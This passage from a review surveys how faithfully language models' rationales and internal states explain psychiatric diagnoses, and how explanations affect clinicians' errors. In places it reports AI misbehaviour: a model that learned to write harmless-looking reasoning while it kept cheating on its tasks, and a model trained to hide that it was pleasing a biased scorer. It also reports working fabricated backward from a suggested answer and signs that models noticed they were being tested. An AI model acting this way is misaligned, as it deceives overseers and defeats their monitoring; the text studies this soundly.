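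A clinical psychologist rated 48 of Qwen's rationales on a scale from 1 to 4. Half came from predictions based on written clinical data alone, and half from predictions that also used the scan material. Average faithfulness was 2.08 to 2.17 without the scan material and 2.79 to 2.83 with it, and the rationales repeatedly included unverified clinical details. These are one person's ratings of one small model, and they are judgements of the text, so they cannot show what caused a prediction. The higher ratings for rationales with scan material call for particular caution, because the content of the scan seemed to matter little.

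### Can a rationale be faithful without mentioning a hint?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a rationale alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. They set four conditions for a faithful rationale. Its steps must make a difference to the answer, and the answer must depend on them. It must include every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every calculation. The reasoning should also be sound, but they apply this condition less strictly because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

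One proposed explanation for the failures is that a language model performs many calculations in parallel, while a rationale is a single sequence of text, so the text covers only some of them. Evidence from inside models supports this. It also explains why damaging a rationale often doesn't change the answer. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working, the model still gave 12 as the square root of 144, because it could reach the answer another way.

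Barez and colleagues count such a step as failing the first condition. That seems too strict for a diagnosis. A sixth symptom of depression is still relevant even though five would have been enough, and a clinician would want the rationale to include it.

Of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, about 22% relied on it to show how a model worked. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 (40%) did.

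Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of the argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They say that hint tests count incomplete rationales as unfaithful, because a rationale may leave out the hint and still describe reasoning that led to the answer. They tested this on rationales that had failed a hint test, using general-knowledge and science questions and mostly small models.

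One test replaced each rationale with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so those answers had depended on the rationales. A second method makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. In one model, at least half of the rationales that the method could test contained a step that influenced the answer. The two methods often gave conflicting results about which models were faithful, which is a reason not to rely on either alone.

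Next, they measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the rationale. P is the probability that the model assigns to the hinted answer. The old rationale is written without the hint, and the new one is written with the hint but doesn't mention it.

direct effect = P(hint, old rationale) − P(no hint, old rationale)

indirect effect = P(no hint, new rationale) − P(no hint, old rationale)

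Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 0.20 without the hint and with the old rationale. Adding the hint while keeping the old rationale raises P to 0.50, a direct effect of 0.30. Removing the hint but inserting the new rationale gives 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.25. The new rationale has carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found positive indirect effects in all three small models when the hint was a professor's opinion. When the hint was hidden in the question's metadata, the direct effect was usually larger.

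This is good evidence that a rationale can be a cause of the answer, but it is less reassuring for a clinician. Suppose the referring doctor's suspicion leads a model to write at length about early waking and fatigue and to skip last spring. That rationale may produce the label "major depressive disorder", but the clinician still doesn't know why the rationale was one-sided. Leaving out the referral would mislead her even if it counts as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness.

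The reply's remaining argument is weaker. When the models answered the same question many times, the chance that at least one rationale mentioned the professor rose, reaching nearly 90% after 16 attempts for one model. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions come from limited space. But if a model mentions a hint in only 5% of its rationales, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is already 56%, and a clinician usually sees only one rationale. More attempts hardly raised the small models' chance of mentioning hidden hints. The program that checked rationales for mentions of the hint also found only 31% of the mentions that people had identified, although the results of the first two methods held up when the researchers used only rationales without any of the hint's words.

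Barez and colleagues respond briefly that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all rationales are faithful, and both groups recommend checking rationales with other methods.

Training can make those checks harder. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that reading rationales helped reveal when a model was cheating on its tasks. But when they rewarded the model for rationales that looked acceptable, it learned to write harmless-looking ones and kept cheating. A vendor that trains a diagnostic model to write rationales that psychiatrists approve of could unintentionally cause a similar problem. The rationales would look better, but the psychiatrists would lose one way of noticing that the model was using a shortcut.

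### Checking a rationale against the record

A rationale that didn't cause the answer can still be useful, because it contains claims a clinician can check. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook knowledge. The justification is unfaithful, but it helps a doctor verify the diagnosis. They warn that it may also lead the doctor to trust the model too much.

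Suppose the rationale for the invented patient reads: "She has had five symptoms of depression for at least two weeks, has no history of mania and has no medical cause for her symptoms." The clinician checks the transcript and finds that it broadly supports the first claim, but statement 7 casts serious doubt on the second and statement 8 leaves the third unsupported. The clinician still doesn't know whether either unsupported claim influenced the label.

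Clinicians can check a diagnosis by disputing the claims in its rationale only if the rationale covers every diagnostic criterion, as a rule-based record with "not established" entries does. If a rationale for major depression lists five symptoms but doesn't mention mania, the clinician has no claim about mania to dispute.

A second model's agreement is a poor substitute for this check. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, MiniMax and MedGemma chose the same answer 94% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. Two models might both label the patient depressed, one because of her sleep and the other because of her father's death. The clinician learns more by comparing the evidence each model cites with the transcript than by counting how many models agree, especially if only one of them mentions last spring.

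## What can study of the model's internals add?

Ablation and hint tests can show that a referring doctor's suspicion changed a label, but not how the model processed it. Research on a model's inner workings, which *Explainability of Large Language Models* calls *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to answer the third question about the invented patient's label: what computation produced it?

A language model reading a transcript turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, which it then adjusts through a series of layers. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and uses 5,376 numbers per fragment. The list at a given layer is the model's *internal state* at that point. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, such as "early waking", because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them.

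### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on internal states instead of text. To build one for early waking, they would:

1. Collect passages that report early waking and similar passages that don't.
2. Run the model on each passage and save its internal state at one layer.
3. Train a logistic regression to tell the two groups of saved states apart.
4. Try it on new passages.

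The regression now computes the weighted sum z = w·h + b and converts it into a probability, where h is the internal state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The weights also define the direction in which the state shifts when a text mentions early waking.

A probe that works on new passages shows that the state contains information about early waking. The model may still make no use of it. To find out, researchers *steer* the model by adding or subtracting some of the direction while it runs:

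new h = h + α × w

For example, if a state has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the probe has weights (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the probe gives 0.73. Subtracting the weights once changes the state to (0.5, 2) and lowers the probe's result to 0.10. Subtracting the weights always lowers the result, so the drop is not evidence of anything. The test is whether the model's own output changes, for example from "major depressive disorder" to something less definite. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies this method to emotions, describes it as turning a diagnostic tool into a causal intervention. A careful tester would also push the state equally far in a random direction, since any large push may disturb the output. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) notes that the effects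 often depend on the model's design and don't grow in proportion to the push.

### Depression symptoms inside Gemma

Few studies seem to have used these techniques on psychiatric material. One of the most detailed is *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, by Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026). They searched Gemma-3-27B's internals for representations of three groups of symptoms: mood (including guilt and poor concentration), somatic (appetite, sleep, movement and fatigue) and suicidality.

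The researchers took 51 short symptom descriptions from six sources, including the DSM-5 and the PHQ-9, and had Claude rewrite them in the same third-person style. This was necessary because one source in a pilot used bullet points, and the model's internal states for that source differed from those for all the others, whatever the symptom. They then averaged the states for each symptom group. These averages, or "symptom vectors", serve the same purpose as a probe's weights. The groups were most distinct at layer 21.

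Next, they scored 423 new passages from a memoir, a clinical handbook and Reddit against the three vectors. The table gives the median scores.

| Experts' label for the passage | Mood score | Somatic score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Somatic | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

Each symptom's score is highest in the matching group of passages, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the scores agree with clinicians' judgement. But every group scores higher for suicidality than for any other symptom, so a program that labelled each passage with its highest-scoring symptom would probably mark most of the mood passages as suicidal. The source of the passages may also have affected the result, because Reddit posts made up well over half of the somatic and suicidality groups and none of the mood group.

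Zhu and colleagues also built a single depression vector. It separated the 423 passages from descriptions of happy moments with an AUC of 0.789, but the median scores were very close, at 0.229 and 0.218. They say the score is not reliable for a single passage. One of the highest-scoring happy moments was "Their sore throat cleared up". The comparison is also easier than a clinic's task of telling depression from grief or thyroid disease.

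This study read the internal states without changing them. It therefore shows that Gemma distinguishes some symptoms, but not that these distinctions would affect a diagnosis. It also has no vector for mania. Because the somatic group includes sleep disturbance, the three hours' sleep in statement 7 might raise the somatic score and so count towards depression.

*Navigating through the hidden embedding space* (2025) changes a model's internal states to improve its performance rather than explain it. The researchers compared the states for correct and incorrect symptom classifications of the same Reddit posts, then added the difference to the model's states as it ran. That difference may make the model more accurate without corresponding to any one symptom.

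### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only concepts that someone has chosen in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that splits an internal state into many *features* without anyone choosing the concepts first. A feature here is a recurring pattern in the internal state, whereas in SHAP it is a part of the input.

The network first calculates how active each feature is, then uses the active features to rebuild the state:

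fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

rebuilt x = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the original state, fᵢ the activity of feature i, dᵢ the pattern it adds, and eᵢ, bᵢ and c are values learned in training. Training minimises

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. A state of several hundred mixed numbers then becomes a short list of active features. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They test whether a feature affects the output by fixing its activity at zero or at a high value and letting the model continue.

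Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, were concerned that classifiers for suicidal thoughts rely too heavily on topics that are common in the training data and respond too little to rare ones. They trained ALBERT, a small language model, to detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts, then used a sparse autoencoder to split its 768-number internal states into 4,096 features. They compared a version trained on real posts with one trained on posts written by ChatGPT plus 30% of the real ones. For each topic, they measured how much the average feature activity differed from that for unrelated Reddit posts, on a scale from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (no overlap).

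| Topic | Trained on real posts | Trained on mostly synthetic topics plus 30% of real posts |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.903 | 0.824 |
| Hopelessness | 0.217 | 0.200 |
| Relationship problems | 0.178 | 0.513 |
| Anxiety | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| Racism | 0.024 | 0.239 |
| Immigration | 0.015 | 0.199 |

The first version hardly distinguished posts about racism or immigration from unrelated ones, which is useful for a developer to know. The second version's improvement is harder to interpret because the test posts on each topic were synthetic, while the unrelated posts came from real people. A model trained on synthetic posts may partly have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style.

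The distances also don't show what drives the predictions. Unemployment may stand out because the classifier relies on it too much, or because posts about it use distinctive words. Changing the features and seeing how the prediction responds could show which explanation is right, but Ghanadian and colleagues leave that test to future work.

Two other studies train the autoencoder with labels, so that some features correspond to chosen clinical concepts. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) has a model read people's answers to eight open questions, then uses an autoencoder to predict their PHQ-9 scores from the model's internal states. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) pairs symptoms of depression with symptoms of mania, such as low self-esteem with grandiosity, and steers the model along these pairs. It studies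 symptom-like patterns in the model's own behaviour, but similar features might help a developer check whether a diagnostic model registers mania at all.

A feature with a readable name isn't necessarily important to how the model works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), separately assesses whether features are meaningful to people, whether they reflect the model's actual mechanism and whether they are useful for changing its behaviour.

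### Attribution graphs and a case of preeclampsia

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features in a model lead to one another and to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a replacement for part of the model, built from features that people can try to name. This one had 30 million.
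2. Run a prompt, record the active features, and add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the next word.
4. Drop the weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. Go back to the original model, suppress a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

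The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. In a simple example, the original model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as the graph predicted.

In the medical example, the patient was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

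The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. The pregnancy features contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis, were also active, but more weakly. The preeclampsia features activated features for its other symptoms, including the model's two most likely answers.

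The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped to produce the first answer, and that the model had a second diagnosis available that didn't appear in that answer. For the invented patient, an equivalent result would be that features for bipolar disorder are active while only depression appears in the report.

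The unexplained share of the computation is hard to quantify. Lindsey and colleagues call the diagram a partial account and say that many other medical features were active, some with no obvious bearing on the case. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one part of the text rather than another, which is a serious gap when the text is a long interview.

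The case was also a textbook one, and another example was less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model's next question was about chest pain, which is a sensible way to distinguish heart failure from a heart attack or a related emergency. But the features for the emergency received only weak input from his symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses. Psychiatric cases are more likely to resemble this example than the textbook one.

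### Internal states that a model can put into words

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a technique that returns a list of words instead. The technique, called the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how much a small change in the model's internal state would raise or lower the chance of each word in its vocabulary, now or later in the text. Averaging these effects over 1,000 texts separates the words the model is generally disposed to produce from those it produces in one particular context.

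The lens turns an internal state into a ranked list of words, some of which appear in neither the input nor the output. For example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done". Researchers can test a reading by swapping the amounts of two words in the internal state and letting the model continue. When they suppressed this whole class of states, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

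For the invented patient, a developer could check whether "mania" appears in the list after the model reads statement 7. If it does and the report never mentions mania, the model represented mania internally but left it out of the report. If it doesn't appear, the result is inconclusive. The lens cannot read most of the model's features, its readings from the early layers are mostly noise, and the basic version covers only concepts that the model can write as a single fragment, which excludes many diagnoses. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the technique, reproduces a small example on an open model.

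Research with the lens also raises a problem for tests that use invented patients. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens's output during a model's safety test, and that suppressing the corresponding internal states could bring out harmful behaviour that the test had missed. This doesn't show that a diagnostic model treats a vignette differently from a real interview, but a developer could use the same method to check.

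### Finding shortcuts and checking rationales

Suppose a tool labels women as depressed more readily than men with the same symptoms. The easiest test is to change "she" to "he" in the transcript and run the tool again. However, a model may infer a patient's sex or ethnicity from other details that remain after the pronouns are changed. A probe could detect this inference, and steering could reverse it without changing the transcript. If the label then changes, the model was probably relying on the inference.

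*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) provides some of the groundwork by mapping roughly where five models hold information about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. One of its methods is *activation patching*, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. A developer could copy the part that represents age from a 70-year-old's case into a 20-year-old's and see whether the diagnosis changes.

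A change would not prove that the model had used an improper shortcut. In the preeclampsia case, for example, pregnancy was rightly the strongest influence. Even when the technical result is clear, a clinician has to judge whether a characteristic is a legitimate reason for a diagnosis.

Internal tests can also expose a false rationale. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that involved finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The written working looked like a forward calculation, but the graph showed that the model had divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8 for the cosine. Suppressing the features involved in this backward step made 0.8 less likely, and changing the suggested answer changed the working to match. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation,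 and the suggested answer had no such effect.

Unlike a hint test, the graph shows where the suggestion entered the model's computation, which would help a developer find out how a referral note had influenced a diagnosis. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the graph couldn't show why the model used the suggestion.

In another experiment, they examined a model that colleagues had trained to please a biased scoring program and to hide this. One feature related to those biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. Suppressing such features reduced one of the resulting habits, adding an unrequested verse to a poem, from about 48% to 12%. Here too, the fault had been planted. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss an important problem, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

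### What a clinician would need

None of these results shows that a finding is true of the patient. A strong "early waking" feature means the model detected early waking in the text, but the patient may have been mistaken or the transcript wrong. Like a high SHAP score, it can't establish that the patient meets a criterion. Suppressing the preeclampsia features explained the model's question, but the woman would still need an examination and tests.

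The main users before release are therefore developers and technical auditors. A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand an attribution graph, and longer to test it, so this can't be done during an appointment. The public tool *circuit-tracer* builds these graphs and lets users change the features, but it works only on models for which someone has already trained the replacement parts. A hospital that rents a commercial model would usually depend on the developer to do the work.

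Before a clinician could use the results, somebody would have to turn features into clinical findings. Researchers' names for features are rough, and a feature called "sleep problems" may respond both to insomnia and to the reduced need for sleep in mania. Psychiatrists would have to check such names against passages that describe one symptom without the other. Each finding would then need a link to the patient's words as evidence, and each claim about its influence on the model's label would need a result that a clinician can interpret, such as how often the label changed when the developer suppressed the feature.

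To take invented figures, a developer might report that reversing the model's estimate of the patient's sex changed the label in 12 of 400 test interviews, and that suppressing its features for past mania changed the label in only 3 of the 50 interviews that described a manic episode. A psychiatrist who read the second result would know, without having to read a graph, to ask about past mania herself whatever the report says.

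## Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Evidence links and alternative diagnoses protect a patient only if a clinician uses them to notice a wrong label from the model. To test this, researchers have to show clinicians some wrong labels and see what they decide.

### Liking, trusting, following and deciding correctly

Studies of explanations often fail to distinguish whether clinicians like an explanation, trust the system, follow its advice, or make the correct decision. The CHiRPE ratings measured only whether clinicians liked the explanations.

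How much clinicians like an output is a poor substitute for the other measures. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, clinically trained raters read psychological advice from GPT-4 and from the experts of a Swedish newspaper column. They couldn't tell which was which, but they gave better ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. Some of them may have guessed that an expert wrote the answers they already liked.

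Even accuracy can mislead unless researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians working alone diagnose 70% of patients correctly. With a tool, they are correct for 90% of the patients it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. If the tool is right 80% of the time, their overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78

Overall accuracy rises from 70 to 78% with the tool, but clinicians get only 30% of cases right when the tool is wrong. If those cases are no harder to diagnose than others, clinicians would have got 70% of them right alone. At a hospital where the tool is right for only 60% of patients, overall accuracy falls to 66%. The tool has to be right for more than two thirds of patients to raise accuracy above the 70% that clinicians reach alone.

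Some experiments can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases where the advice was correct, as its researchers acknowledge, so a participant who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have scored full marks.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical care, gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three with planted errors. The researchers wanted enough errors to measure overreliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. They put the errors in borderline decisions, where a real system might go wrong. One error in four is still a lot, and clinicians may check less carefully when a tool is wrong less often.

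### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion because a machine made it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software did not prompt her.

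The invented patient's psychiatrist could make either error. If she reads statement 7 and still accepts "major depressive disorder", she makes an error of commission. If she never asks about mania because the report leaves out statement 7, she makes an error of omission. An explanation might prevent the error of commission, but one that covers only the cited evidence can do little to prevent the omission.

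The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
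|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced groups did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, rather than how a real product performs.

### Choosing antidepressants with a faulty recommender

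The best-known psychiatric experiment predates today's language models. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1), and a clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose.

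Each clinician saw 17 scenarios. Five had no recommendation, and the other 12 had a drug recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. A third of these recommendations were for a poor drug. Each recommendation came with no explanation, an uninformative "placebo" explanation that mentioned diagnostic codes, four features of the patient's history, or prescribing rules such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

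| Explanation | Accuracy with a correct recommendation | Accuracy with an incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians' accuracy was 0.357 without any recommendation. Incorrect recommendations lowered it to 0.299 on average, while correct ones raised it to 0.384, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Among the explanations, only patient features shown with an incorrect recommendation brought accuracy clearly below the 0.357 baseline.

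In the experiment, none of the explanations reliably helped clinicians to reject a poor drug. The prescribing rules came closest, possibly because a clinician can compare a rule with the patient. Feature explanations may have made the wrong advice more harmful, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this because the four results for incorrect recommendations did not differ reliably from one another.

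Clinicians were about as confident when the advice was wrong as when it was right or absent, with average ratings between 3.62 and 3.67 out of 5. The kind of explanation had no detectable effect on how helpful they found the recommendation. Clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful but were less likely to follow them. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

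Most clinicians, then, ignored the advice, and this also led to avoidable errors. They would have scored 0.667 by always taking the top recommendation, but those who saw it averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored alone. Jacobs and colleagues had labelled each recommendation as the work of a different model, so clinicians could not learn from experience how far to trust the source. A psychiatrist who used one tool in a clinic for months would have more experience to judge it by.

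### Showing clinicians that a model is biased

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a deliberately biased model. As The Hospitalist reports, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

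Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a study in which predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

This result is discouraging because the explanations exposed the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A faithful explanation of a bad model should be a warning, but the clinicians did not treat it as one. A psychiatrist might more easily recognise "her father died" as poor grounds for diagnosing depression, but this experiment didn't test explanations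 of that kind.

### Language models and planted mistakes since 2025

Psychiatry has few experiments of this sort with language models. Leung and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of decision support, of which 13 used written cases and one used a simulated training exercise.

An autism tool provides the closest test of evidence links. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, built ADIS, which uses a small language model to label each sentence of a child's record with any DSM-5 autism criterion it seems to describe. For example, "He does not interact much with other children" gets a coloured underline for one of the social criteria. The program then counts the criteria and suggests a diagnosis. A slider makes the labelling stricter or more lenient, and the suggestion changes with it. The design is traceable and rule-based, and it keeps the full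 text on screen.

Twenty-one clinicians each judged four real cases, two with ADIS and two without. They were right in 57% of cases with it and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The separate figures for right and wrong suggestions are more interesting:

| | ADIS right | ADIS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians still in training | 68.75% correct | 0% correct |
| Fully trained clinicians | 56.25% correct | 66.67% correct |

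Their confidence was high in both situations. The trainees seem to have accepted the wrong suggestions even though they could see every sentence behind them. But the percentages fit only ten decisions with a wrong suggestion, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians, and those ten concerned just two children, who may have been hard to diagnose anyway. Leroy and colleagues recommend training clinicians to use AI, but it would take a much larger experiment to show that links fail to protect trainees from wrong suggestions.

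The largest recent comparison of explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, using a short description and at least one scan for each. The researchers left the model's errors in the output.

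| Output | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Wrong diagnosis followed when its explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the top choice | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column only partly supports that claim, since radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation.

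Part of the gain may come from the model's accuracy, which was highest when it wrote out its steps. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But when the researchers kept only cases the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. This restriction also removed the cases where the format most affected the model's answer.

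Radiologists shown a ranked list of diagnoses, each with a short justification, often accepted the top one even when it was wrong. This is worrying if a differential diagnosis is meant to prevent premature closure. The errors with the list occurred in different cases from those with the other formats, so some radiologists might have made the same mistakes unaided. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that adding alternatives to a report is enough to make a clinician consider them.

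These cases were already complete, whereas a psychiatrist interviewing a patient is still collecting evidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested suggestions that appeared while physicians were questioning simulated patients, and it too reports a sign of overreliance. If "depression" appears on the screen after five minutes, the psychiatrist may ask more about sleep and never ask how the patient was last spring.

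Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, but it measures whether physicians copy a chatbot's text, not whether they catch its errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some physicians received material from a chatbot before seeing the patient. A classifier trained to distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot did little better than chance, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that physicians did not adopt the chatbot's text directly. But a physician can accept a wrong suggestion and still write the note in her own words, and the comparison did not separate correct advice from incorrect advice.

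### What makes clinicians trust a tool

Interviews help explain how clinicians decide whether to rely on a model. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), researchers watched five psychologists at a Danish online clinic try a program called PrISM on four invented patients. The program uses questionnaire answers and background details to choose among treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. It plots the probability of each with its uncertainty, then lists the features for and against its choice.

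The explanations did help with one patient. The psychologists were unsure about him because his questionnaire totals were all low. PrISM's list showed that he had reported having a phobia, which several of them had overlooked. An explanation can therefore help clinicians catch their own oversights as well as errors in the model's output.

But trust also grew for a less reliable reason. One psychologist said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both might be wrong. Agreement is useful evidence only if the clinician and the model make different mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the clinician is right 70% of the time and the model 80%.

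- If their errors are independent, they are both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%. When they agree, they are right 56/62, or 90%, of the time.
- If the clinician makes every mistake that the model makes, plus some of her own, they are both right in 70% of cases and both wrong in 20%. When they agree, they are right 70/90, or 78%, of the time, which is slightly worse than the model alone.

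PrISM probably falls somewhere between these, because it was trained on the treatments that psychologists at the same clinic chose, including any mistakes they tend to share.

All five psychologists considered it a serious limitation that PrISM didn't read what patients had written in their own words. One explained that the scores can look like clear-cut depression until the text shows that the clinic should turn the patient away. The invented patient is an example, because a depression questionnaire would record statements 1 to 5 but contain no questions about mania. The psychologists were willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not reject patients or make diagnoses.

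For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 adolescents, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 developers about software that infers mental states from phones and wearable devices. Some interviewees wanted to see the variables and raw data. One clinician wanted to know the cut-offs, and asked why one should be 15 and not 20. These are sensible things to request for an audit because a person can check them.

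Of the 80 people, 22 wanted the output to fit other sources they trusted and 17 wanted it to fit their own beliefs or experience, while 11 mentioned clear criteria and seven mentioned seeing the variables. These counts come from open conversations, so someone who didn't mention criteria may still want them. Rai and colleagues warn that people may overvalue an output because it confirms what they already think.

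A clinician who trusts the tool only when it agrees with her won't use it to correct her own mistakes, which undermines one of the main reasons for having it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study of 42 physicians, half of them in psychiatry, participants hoped that AI would add another layer of assessment and reduce errors.

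### Why a reason can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation gives the clinician something to check, but it can also persuade her to agree with the model. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people who received long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. This is risky with language models, which can produce fluent arguments for a wrong diagnosis.

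A clinician who checks an explanation carefully can still miss an error if the explanation is selective. A psychiatrist who follows correct links to statements 1 to 5 may feel that she has audited the diagnosis, even though those statements don't distinguish major depressive disorder from bipolar disorder.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. This may explain why trainees are at particular risk. A trainee can confirm that a child avoids other children, but deciding whether this is autism, anxiety or shyness requires experience that she lacks and hoped the tool would make up for.

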